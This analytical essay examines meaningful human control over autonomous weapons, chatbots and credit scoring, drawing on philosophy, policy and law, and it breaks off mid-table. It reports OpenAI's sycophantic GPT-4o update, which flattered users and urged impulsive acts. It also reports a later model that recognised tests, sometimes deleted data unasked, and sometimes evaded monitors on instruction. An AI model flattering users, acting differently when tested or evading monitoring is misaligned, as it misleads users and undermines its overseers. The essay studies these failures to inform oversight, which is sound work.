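People usually have several reasons for an action, and the tracking condition does not specify which of them a system should follow. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2020) order these reasons by their distance from the action. In their example, quoted by Veluwenkamp (2022), the driver of a car that is about to steer right may intend to leave the motorway, go home, get to bed early and do well at work. The intention to steer right is a proximal reason, close to the action in time and narrow in content. The plan to get home safely is more distal, and values and social norms are more distal still.

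Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the distinction to a car that can switch between manual and automatic driving. In Kozlovski's retelling, Lucy is on her way home and wants to drive, and the car lets her. A few minutes later, its sensors detect an obstruction in the road. Lucy isn't slowing down, so the car takes back control and prevents a collision. Its designers could produce this behaviour with a simple rule: the car acts on the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. Lucy's wish to drive meets this condition at first, but later conflicts with the more distal reason of safety.

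Good driving from moment to moment is not enough either. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that such a car might slow, merge and give way perfectly and still fail to track its driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly.

Once the weapon is in the air, the officer has no proximal reasons for it to follow. She does not intend to destroy a particular vehicle at 2.14, because she doesn't know that it is there. She has only distal reasons, which are to stop the column, spare the farmers and obey the law of war. By Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's rule, this need not count against the weapon, since distal reasons take priority. But Lucy's car could respond when safety suddenly required a different action, because its sensors could detect the obstruction. The officer's weapon has no sensor for a surrender or a ceasefire, so it serves her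 distal reasons only as far as she and its designers have turned them into settings.

### Whose reasons are they?

Veluwenkamp finds the word "reason" ambiguous. A motivating reason is the belief and desire that move a person to act, as in Davidson's theory. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone knows it. Someone who takes an umbrella to work on a dry day, believing that it will rain, has a motivating reason but no normative one. The difference could be fatal in the officer's case, because a weapon that follows her motivating reasons will attack a line of tractors carrying refugees if she mistakes it for enemy armour.

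Veluwenkamp argues that the tracking condition must concern normative reasons, because the theories of individual responsibility it is based on are about such reasons. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons, but according to these theories she is not in control, because she cannot act on the good reasons she has to stop.

This leads to a problem about responsibility. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio hold that identifying the people whose reasons a system tracks helps determine who controls it. But many moral theories treat normative reasons as agent-neutral, meaning that a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. To a classical utilitarian, the refugees' suffering counts against the attack for the officer, the programmer and the defence minister alike. A weapon that held its fire for that reason would not be tracking any one person's reasons, so the tracking condition could not show which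 of the three was in control.

Veluwenkamp considers three solutions. Defenders of the theory could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but they would then have to reject many forms of consequentialism. They could let systems track motivating reasons, which are mental states and so always belong to someone, but they would then lose the support of the theories of individual responsibility. His preferred solution is to stop using tracking to assign responsibility and use only tracing.

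Baum and colleagues try to keep the link between tracking and responsibility by tying reasons to roles. The leader of a research group has a reason to keep manuscripts confidential because she belongs to an institution with a confidentiality policy, and a reason to make time for students because she supervises them. Even if such norms ultimately rest on reasons that everybody shares, they become part of her instructions to an AI agent because of the positions she holds. An agent that follows those instructions tracks her reasons, and she is responsible because of her roles. Baum and colleagues accept that this restricts the theory to cases where somebody holds such a role.

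This reply works better for armies than for most organisations, because armies define roles carefully. The officer has to take precautions before an attack because she commands it, and the programmer has no such duty. But roles overlap. If a superior approved the mission, he may have had the same duty to spare the refugees, and the weapon's failure to track that duty won't show which of the two was at fault. An investigator would have to find out who knew about the tractors and who could have changed the settings, and the tracing condition is meant for questions of this kind. Veluwenkamp's solution therefore seems to give up little that an investigator would need.

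### When reasons run out

Even if everyone agreed whose reasons count, those reasons might not settle what the system should do, a problem Kozlovski calls "reasons underdetermination". In an example he takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, a person must choose between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither is better, but it would be strange to call them exactly equal in value and toss a coin.

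Kozlovski's military example is a mutiny over unpaid wages or poor conditions. Commanders have dealt with mutinies by negotiating and by executing people, and the officer in charge has a great deal of discretion. A system could give every factor a precise weight and calculate an ideal response, but Kozlovski finds the idea absurd. More information or computing power would not help if several responses are reasonable and none is best. He thinks Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale has the same problem, because placing every reason on it requires a common unit that may not exist. Restricting the system to normative reasons doesn't help either, since these are often the reasons that leave a choice open.

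The difficulty also affects tracing. If a system recommends giving an organ to one patient over another, the doctor who accepts the recommendation should be able to justify it. She can't do so by citing the first patient's age when other factors favour the second and nothing determines how to weigh them against each other.

The law of war requires judgements of this sort. It forbids attacks that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage, and two conscientious officers may disagree about whether destroying one tank is worth the risk to a farmhouse.

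Kozlovski leaves the solution to later research but mentions some candidates. Some theorists would have a system make no recommendation when the reasons don't settle the choice, though such a system would be of little use if this happened often. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that people in this position can commit themselves to one option and thereby create a reason for it. Her idea fits preset limits rather well. An officer who rules out any attack within 500 metres of a building has committed herself on a question that reasons left open, and she can answer for her choice. A defender of the tracking condition could add that it requires behaviour to change when the reasons change, which is possible even if the reasons sometimes permit several actions. But if a dilemma arises that nobody foresaw, the settings will determine what the system does without anyone having made a commitment.

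### Wood's case for limits set beforehand

Wood thinks the tracking condition is too strict. He imagines setting his office thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit on a day when he expects a colleague who has a medical condition that makes a cold room dangerous. He now has a moral reason to turn up the heat, but the thermostat cannot respond to that reason. Wood says he still controls the thermostat and has merely forgotten about his colleague. Similarly, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun and is using it criminally.

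He also rejects the demand for human control over each attack as a disguised ban. The demand would rule out every off-the-loop weapon, including missile defenses that few people object to. Human Rights Watch, which supports the demand, has said that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee such control.

In Wood's view, people control these weapons by narrowing what they can do. The hardware sets the outer limits. A weapon that carries a single grenade cannot bring down a multi-storey building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Within those limits, the officer chooses the place and time. Since her weapon confuses tanks with farm machinery, she can keep it away from farmland, or send it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out but tanks may be. She can also narrow the targeting, for instance by requiring several sensors to agree before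 an attack, raising the confidence the weapon needs, or loading a list of markings it must never strike. These settings call for some expertise. Tanks on soft ground produce little vibration, so if an officer required a seismic match there, the weapon might attack nothing.

Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the policy loop, in which people set the rules, and the firing loop, in which the weapon carries them out. The officer is only in the policy loop. Wood considers this sufficient if she is competent, meaning that she can reasonably foresee what the weapon will do and knows how to restrict it. The weapon is then an extension of her will, as a grenade is. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing cannot choose where each fragment goes, and he may kill a civilian. He still controls the grenade, and he decided to throw it.

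Wood contrasts this with systems onto which people offload their will. An analyst may have to approve every strike that a decision-support system recommends, but if he simply defers to the system, he has no meaningful control over any of them. The officer who plans an attack carefully and then releases the weapon has more control than the analyst, even though the analyst is present throughout. This seems right, and it counts against any rule that requires only that a human approve the attack.

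Wood assumes that armies act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. He argues that a lack of control is not what is wrong with off-the-loop weapons, but says he is not necessarily arguing for their use.

Wood's argument is more convincing about responsibility than about safety. An officer who knew about the bulldozers and launched the weapon near a building site cannot blame the weapon. But if the man who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of his gun, such control does not make the people nearby safe. Wood relies on other rules, such as the legal duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, to forbid reckless launches. Effective oversight has to reduce risk, and on his account the preset limits do that only if the officer chooses them well and conditions stay roughly as she expected.

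### The case for someone who can still intervene

Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that conditions will stay as the officer expected. They want people to act as a fail-safe that can stop a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has suggested that autonomous weapons might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, since machines feel no fear or anger. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that weapons that did better on average would not necessarily do better in every situation. Researchers have fooled image-recognition systems into mistaking school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A soldier would not make those mistakes, so a person and a machine together may avoid some errors that either would make alone.

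Amoroso and Tamburrini's strongest point against relying on preset limits is that circumstances can change after a weapon is launched. The Dutch government has taken the position that commanders exercise meaningful human control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini think planning-stage control may work for targets that planners have already located, but not for a weapon that searches for targets after launch. During the Harpy's nine hours in the air, the enemy could move a mobile radar next to a school or a hospital. The state would still owe a duty of care to the people inside, but its agents could no longer do anything to fulfil it.

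A long search also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. Amoroso and Tamburrini use Johannes Himmelreich's definition of control, under which a commander controls an outcome if she can give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and the outcome would not occur without that order. To know that she has this control, she must be confident that the real battlefield resembles the one she pictured when planning. The more people and machines are moving, and the longer the weapon stays in the air, the less confident she can be. If the weapon then kills civilians, she may say that she could not have known it would. International criminal law requires intent or knowledge, so a court might convict nobody. Wood could answer that she should not have launched the weapon knowing so little. That seems a good moral answer, but the court might still acquit her because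 carelessness is not intent.

Robert Sparrow makes another argument, which would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. He holds that a decision to kill someone must acknowledge that the victim is a person, and that when a weapon selects its own target, nobody has decided whether that person should live or die. The argument has force, but anyone who accepts it needs to explain how autonomous weapons differ from artillery, whose crews also kill people they have never seen or thought about individually.

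Peter Asaro has called for a human to make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini are less strict and accept that systems such as Iron Dome can select their own targets when they are shielding people from incoming rockets and a supervisor can step in. But they doubt that supervision would be enough for fast offensive weapons, because the supervisor may have no time to think and people tend to trust what a machine has already decided. They therefore want high levels of human control by default, with exceptions only for particular weapons and uses that states have agreed on.

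Wood points out that long-range shells, fire-and-forget missiles and anti-tank mines already strike after the people who used them can no longer stop them. He agrees that precautions should increase with the delay between launch and impact, so the two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. Neither should worry much about a weapon that searches for tanks for ten minutes in an empty desert, because a supervisor would have little to notice and act on in that time. But nine hours spent searching for radars near a town should worry both, because the facts that justified the launch may stop being true while the weapon is in the air. They differ over who may judge that nothing important will change. Wood would leave that judgment to a competent officer, while Amoroso and Tamburrini would let the officer rely on it only where states had already agreed to the exception.

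### US policy and the UN talks

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, refers to judgement rather than control. It calls for commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 version, as Wood quotes it, requires among other things that a weapon be readily understandable to trained operators, give them transparent feedback on its status, and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. An officer who understood her weapon and set its limits carefully could arguably meet this standard without watching the attack.

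The directive sets additional requirements for human-supervised weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini, writing before the 2023 revision, report that operators must be able to stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Armed forces may use these weapons to defend bases and crewed vehicles against attacks that are too fast or too numerous, as long as the weapons do not select people as targets.

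International talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's expert group has replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood thinks this is probably because some states had come to see the older phrase as too political. The group's 2025 draft would also require a weapon's effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using it, which is close to the tracing condition. "Context-appropriate", like "appropriate" in the American directive, leaves open whether limits set before launch are enough.

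In November 2026 the convention's parties met to decide whether to start negotiating a binding treaty. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A group of seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate the treaty within a year. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and an all-night session ended early on 21 November without agreement on a treaty mandate. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, the parties settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. The Guardian's account stresses Russia's objections, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots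 agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker result to both Russian and US opposition.

The expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Until states agree on something more specific, each has to decide under the existing law of war whether an officer may rely on a grid square, a time window and a target type.

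## OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update and what developers control

A company that runs a chatbot has more control over it than an officer has over a weapon after launch, because the company can see how the chatbot behaves in use and replace the model behind it at any time. OpenAI could do both with ChatGPT in April 2025, but it still released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and had to withdraw it a few days later.

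The GPT‑4o update that OpenAI withdrew was sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

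### What OpenAI changed and what it tested

OpenAI starts with a base model, trains it on examples of ideal responses, and then uses reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes responses to prompts, OpenAI rates them with a set of reward signals, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the model behaves.

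For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, though people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

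OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account describes an experiment that removed the changes one at a time. OpenAI could therefore undo the behaviour before it knew exactly what had caused it.

It had checked the model in four ways before release.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
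| Expert spot checks | How the model felt to experienced staff | Some thought it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | Did not stop the release |
| A/B test | How a small group of users responded to the new model | They seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but that work was not part of the release process. The uneasy testers had mostly complained about tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh a few experts' unease against the model's good results. It launched the model and later called that the wrong decision.

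The A/B test was the least suitable check for this fault because the model was flattering the people who judged it. OpenAI was watching the wrong place, like Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio's security guard.

### How the fault came to light

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives along with a user's messages. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes this as a temporary fix. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

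Users had a large part in exposing the fault. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) links the withdrawal to their complaints, and OpenAI thanked the people who had spoken up. One explanation for why users both liked the model and complained about it is that a thumbs-up rates a single reply. Someone can enjoy a reply that praises their business plan, then enjoy it less after finding that the model praises every plan.

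OpenAI had effective control over the model's sycophancy throughout. It chose the reward signals, could have withheld the update, and removed it in about a day once it decided to. Before the release, however, it lacked monitoring control over sycophancy, because none of the many things it measured was sycophancy. The furnace engineer has a chance of noticing that her gauge has failed, but OpenAI's measurements were all working, so it had no such failure to notice.

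OpenAI knew what behavior it wanted from the model. Its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy.

Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems, even those it could not yet measure well, and to announcing even small updates. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored responses for sycophancy while training GPT-5, its next major model, and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model 0.052. In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy fell by 69 per cent for free users and 75 per cent for paying users.

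A model trained to improve a score tends to do well on similar scores, so the live measurements are probably better evidence than the fixed test. OpenAI published the comparison in August, more than three months after withdrawing the update. The most recent GPT-4o still scored almost three times as high for sycophancy as GPT-5's main model. If people were using that version after the rollback, restoring an earlier model had left a good deal of sycophancy in place.

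### Matthias's responsibility gap

Two decades earlier, Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the makers of learning machines cannot have the control that responsibility requires. He adopted Fischer and Ravizza's idea that people are responsible only for what they suitably control. In his version, they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between alternatives.

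With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. For a candle, common knowledge of how candles behave serves the same purpose. Someone who burns down his house with a candle that is working normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects candles to explode.

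Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning. Matthias imagines an office tower whose elevators adapt to the flow of passengers. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might prove that average waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait. Matthias concludes that holding the manufacturer responsible would be unjust. He calls this a "responsibility gap", in which nobody has enough control over the machine to take responsibility for what it does.

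Matthias thinks programmers lose control gradually. Someone who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct it. The designer of a neural network can find out what it has learned only by giving it test inputs. If the machine also learns by trial and error while in use, its designer has to allow some errors, because the machine could not learn without them. Software agents and space vehicles may act beyond what Matthias calls their creator's "observation horizon", where the creator learns of a fault too late. He doubts that society will give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

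This partly fits GPT-4o, since OpenAI could learn how the model behaved only by testing it, and the tests missed something important. But unlike the elevators, which keep changing after the manufacturer sells them, the GPT-4o update was a trained model that OpenAI could examine before release. Memory is a partial exception, because OpenAI found that it made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. The model also stayed well within OpenAI's observation horizon.

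OpenAI lacked a test for sycophancy, and within four months it was reporting results from one. Its ignorance in April was therefore due more to what it had chosen to measure than to the nature of learning machines. Matthias leaves some room for this kind of criticism. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive elevators without a proper warning, but he treats that as separate from responsibility for the executive's wait.

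### Enablers and indirect blame

In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that there are no responsibility gaps. When an autonomous machine causes harm, they claim, either nobody deserves blame or the blame belongs indirectly to people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. In their later paper, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that the idea of a gap is incoherent, because it requires blame to be fitting when nobody can be blamed. If blame is fitting, they say, there is a reason to blame someone, and there cannot be a reason to do the impossible.

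This argument works only if "fitting" means that there is a reason to blame someone. A defender of Matthias need not say that blame is fitting at all, since much of his concern is that it is unjust to blame people who lacked control. Veluwenkamp's *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes that philosophers divide the concept of a responsibility gap into two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

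The case for indirect blame does not depend on the incoherence argument. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks set three conditions for blaming someone who has failed in an obligation:

- The person or organisation must be a moral agent.
- They must have had causal control, which means that they performed the action or caused its consequences.
- They must have known that it was wrong or would have unacceptable consequences, or they should have known.

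An excuse can defeat blame at any of these points, but sometimes it shows that somebody else is to blame. Suppose a factory machine fails and injures a worker because the safety officers and facility managers never put a crucial safety measure in place. The people running that part of the factory are involved in the accident, but they have an excuse because the measure was not their job. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call them "operators" because they contribute directly to what the factory does. The safety officers and managers are "enablers", who make it possible for others to act, and they are indirectly to blame. A fully autonomous car has no operators in this sense, so any blame for a crash has to go to its enablers. The term is broader than "developer" because it includes regulators.

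Under what the paper calls a duty of moral control, enablers must ensure in advance that a machine can meet its obligations. If they fail, the machine has a control gap and exposes people to more risk than is morally acceptable. A machine may have this gap for years without an accident. The acceptable level of risk may be lower for a machine than for a person doing the same thing.

### Who was to blame for the flattery?

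Suppose that on the Saturday of that weekend the updated model encouraged a woman to quit her job on impulse, and she did. Nobody at OpenAI wrote or saw the reply. By Matthias's reasoning, it is hard to hold anyone responsible for the reply. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would ask whether OpenAI meets their three conditions.

Philosophers often regard organisations as moral agents, and OpenAI trained and released the model, so the remaining condition for blame is knowledge. OpenAI did not know how the model would behave, but it probably should have, because it had discussed the risk, its own Model Spec discouraged the behaviour, and some of its testers were uneasy. Its favourable measurements are a poor excuse because it had not measured the relevant behaviour. OpenAI seems to be indirectly to blame for the woman's loss, which is more plausible than nobody being to blame.

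Operators can usually disregard an AI system's output, but a flattering reply weakens this safeguard because it pleases the person who ought to object to it. This would also weaken any defense by OpenAI that she, as the operator, was free to ignore the advice.

Blame within OpenAI is harder to assign, because the engineers had made changes that each looked beneficial and the testers had reported their unease. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks treat organisations as agents with their own operators and enablers. They suggest that when the operators are blameless and the enablers are not, the organisation probably has a control gap. The testers were operators of the review process, and the enablers were whoever had set it up without a rule for cases where experts were uneasy but the metrics were good. OpenAI similarly describes its review of general behaviour as less robust and formal than its review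 of recognised safety risks.

The main weakness of the control gap as a concept is that it sets no figure for acceptable risk. A fault that harmed only one user in 100,000 would still have harmed 5,000 of ChatGPT's users every week, and someone still has to decide whether that is too many.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose four ways to close a control gap. The most ambitious is to make the machine a full moral agent. Another is meaningful human control, which they use to help a machine and its operators together imitate moral control. The other two reduce the risk so that the machine needs less moral control. Safety engineering surrounds the machine with barriers that prevent an accident or limit the damage. Social control uses self-regulation or law to change the conditions in which the machine operates, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

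OpenAI's remedies were mostly safety engineering. A sycophancy test that can block a launch is a preventive barrier, and a rollback limits damage. OpenAI's promise to announce small updates is self-regulation, and the EU AI Act's requirement that providers monitor certain systems after sale is a legal form of social control.

Each of these methods works better if somebody knows where the gap is. In April 2025 OpenAI took only about a day to restore the old model, but it had released the new one without noticing the fault. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say much more about closing gaps than about finding them. The duty of moral control they describe ought to include looking for latent gaps, which no accident has yet revealed.

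### One reply or the general pattern

The reply the woman received that Saturday suggests that a developer who can retrain a model but cannot predict a given reply has only partial control over the model. OpenAI could have prevented the reply by not releasing the update or by shutting ChatGPT down, but either step would also have stopped millions of harmless replies. It could not have blocked hers alone, because nobody knew about it before she read it. OpenAI therefore had effective control over the reply, but that control was too indiscriminate to be of much use.

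OpenAI had effective control over the pattern, since it made the model more sycophantic and then less so. But it could reverse a change more reliably than it could make the change it wanted. The rollback restored a model whose behaviour OpenAI already knew, whereas the update was meant to make the model's personality more intuitive and effective but produced flattery instead. If control is the ability to carry out a plan reliably, as Joshua Shepherd argues, OpenAI had less control over the pattern than its quick rollback suggests.

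Héder (2020) describes a related limit that he calls the "design-time knowledge gap". Designers have a great deal of power over a complex system, but never enough to simply program moral behaviour into it. The designer of a self-driving car has to deal with a dilemma in advance, without knowing exactly what the situation will be, whereas a driver faces it on the road with the facts in front of her.

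In a footnote, Matthias rejects the idea that control over a pattern might be enough. He argues that even if 97 per cent of elevators run within one per cent of their best performance, this does not guarantee against errors and so does not answer the question of responsibility. But effective oversight has to reduce risk, and a manufacturer that halves the number of long waits has done so even if it cannot say who will still be left waiting.

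One of Matthias's own examples also counts against his argument. A program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images can miss a cancer or report one that isn't there. Its programmers chose to make missed cancers very unlikely and accept more false alarms in return. They cannot predict the result for any one patient, but they can fairly be asked to justify that choice, even if developers are not held responsible for every output regardless of what they could have known.

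When a single output can do serious harm, controlling a model's overall pattern of behavior is not enough. Even if dangerous replies are rare, the developer also needs a way to detect each one and stop it before it does harm.

### What OpenAI monitors in 2026

Developers now publish more about what they watch for. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. A public specification lets outsiders compare what a model does with what its developer intended, and gives the developer a target for training. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI used a large and varied set of examples showing how the principles apply in practice. But the withdrawn GPT-4o update of 2025 showed that a written standard does little unless somebody tests whether models meet it, and OpenAI reached the same conclusion.

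OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes a way to forecast a pattern of behaviour before release. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from inside the company and had the new model write the last turn of each conversation, leaving the earlier turns unchanged. An automated monitor then looked for serious misbehaviour, which OpenAI defines as behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The monitor flagged 34 tasks, or about one in 1,600, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

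A forecast like this estimates how often a model will misbehave, but not when. It also relies on the model behaving the same way in a simulation as in real use. In 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it had recognised a test, up from 2.8 per cent for its predecessor. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed such signs, the difference in serious misbehaviour remained.

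After release, OpenAI monitors all external use in which Astra operates tools, for example to run code or browse the web. The monitor reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this monitoring is meant to show the company how the model behaves so that it can improve the model, and to add a layer of protection. OpenAI still regards training as the main way to prevent misbehaviour. For work inside the company, the monitor can page staff who can stop a task, so they have both kinds of control over a single run.

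The monitoring has become less reliable in one respect, because Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

This system probably would not have caught the flattery of 2025, because a sycophantic reply in an ordinary chat involves no tools and the user may not object to it. Other checks are more relevant. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test set for emotional reliance in October 2025, and the tests for Astra include long simulated conversations on the same subject. OpenAI also tests Astra's accuracy on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. This is a safer use of feedback than the thumbs-up signal because it tests whether the model is accurate instead of rewarding it for being liked. But it can uncover only errors that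 users noticed, and a user who enjoys being flattered has no reason to report the flattery.

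## Credit scores and the person who signs off

People can't ignore a bad credit score the way they can ignore bad advice from a chatbot, because somebody else acts on the score. In Germany, a lender turned down a woman's loan application after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that rates consumers' creditworthiness. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described in broad terms how it calculated scores, but it would not say which factors had gone into hers or how much weight each had, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its business customers made the decisions.

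The woman, whom the courts call OQ, complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who sided with SCHUFA. She appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether SCHUFA had made an automated decision merely by producing the score. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the CJEU ruled that it had, provided the lender drew strongly on the score.

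### Why the court called the score a decision

A SCHUFA score estimates the probability that a person will, for example, repay a loan. SCHUFA puts her in a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as they did. The lender receives the score and grants or refuses the loan.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for a person or affect them to a similar degree. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, so the article did not apply to it. The lender had made a decision, but if an employee had signed the refusal, the lender could have said that it was not solely automated. OQ would then have had no protection under Article 22, even though a computer had largely determined the outcome.

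The CJEU avoided this result by reading "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Its main reason was the score's influence on lenders. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score is too low. The CJEU also reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. If only the lender had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ this information, and the lender could not have given it to her because lenders generally don't have it.

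Not every score counts as a decision under the judgment. The judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023), so a score that lenders often set aside after looking at an applicant's payslips would presumably fall outside the ruling. Where the ruling applies, producing the score is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law authorised it, because that law regulated the use of scores but not their production.

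The lender was in the loop under Baum and Laux's definition, because the process could not produce a refusal without it. But a lender can be necessary to a decision and still contribute almost nothing to its content. The CJEU considered how far the outcome depended on the score, which the definition leaves out. Baum and Laux say that their causal analysis helps to frame the question of whether a score is legally a decision, but does not settle it.

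### What regulators expect of a reviewer

An organisation could try to avoid Article 22 by paying someone to approve whatever the computer recommended. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines adopted in 2017. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) quotes their requirement that human involvement be meaningful, "not a token review". In 2019 the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), summarised the European and British guidance. It said reviewers must weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, not apply it routinely, and have the "authority and competence" to go against it.

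When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent to automate a decision, Article 22 also lets the person affected demand human intervention, give her side and contest the outcome. Under the European guidelines, which the ICO quotes, the reviewer needs "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision" and must thoroughly assess all the relevant data. An applicant who says that the agency has confused her with a namesake should get a reviewer who can look into it and reverse the refusal.

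An automated decision is still automated if a person reviews it afterwards. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaching Article 22 and the duty to inform drivers, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber's systems could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and deactivate them permanently if their ratings stayed low. The authority investigated Uber's practices between 2018 and 2022 after 171 French drivers complained. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first. Uber said it would appeal.

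The CJEU confirmed in the SCHUFA case that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it. Rijo notes that the European Commission later tried to change this reading with its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025, which would rewrite the article as a list of cases in which organisations may automate decisions. In October 2026 Rijo still described the original article as the law.

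### The British test

The United Kingdom has already changed its version of the GDPR. *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling (the automated evaluation of personal characteristics). The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about which arrangements qualify.

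The Act also changed what follows when a decision fails the test. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The new system has been in effect since 5 February 2026. Organisations must tell people about automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health data. A British lender with no real reviewer can therefore often act lawfully if it admits this and provides the safeguards, but not if it relies on a reviewer who does nothing.

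Part 5 contains a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. An agency whose analyst could reject every recommendation but never reads one would pass this test. A bank with the same arrangement would fail the ordinary test, which also requires organisations to show that somebody considered the case.

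The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, lists five criteria for meaningful involvement. Most correspond fairly well to one of the two kinds of control.

| What the ICO expects of the reviewer | Kind of control |
|---|---|
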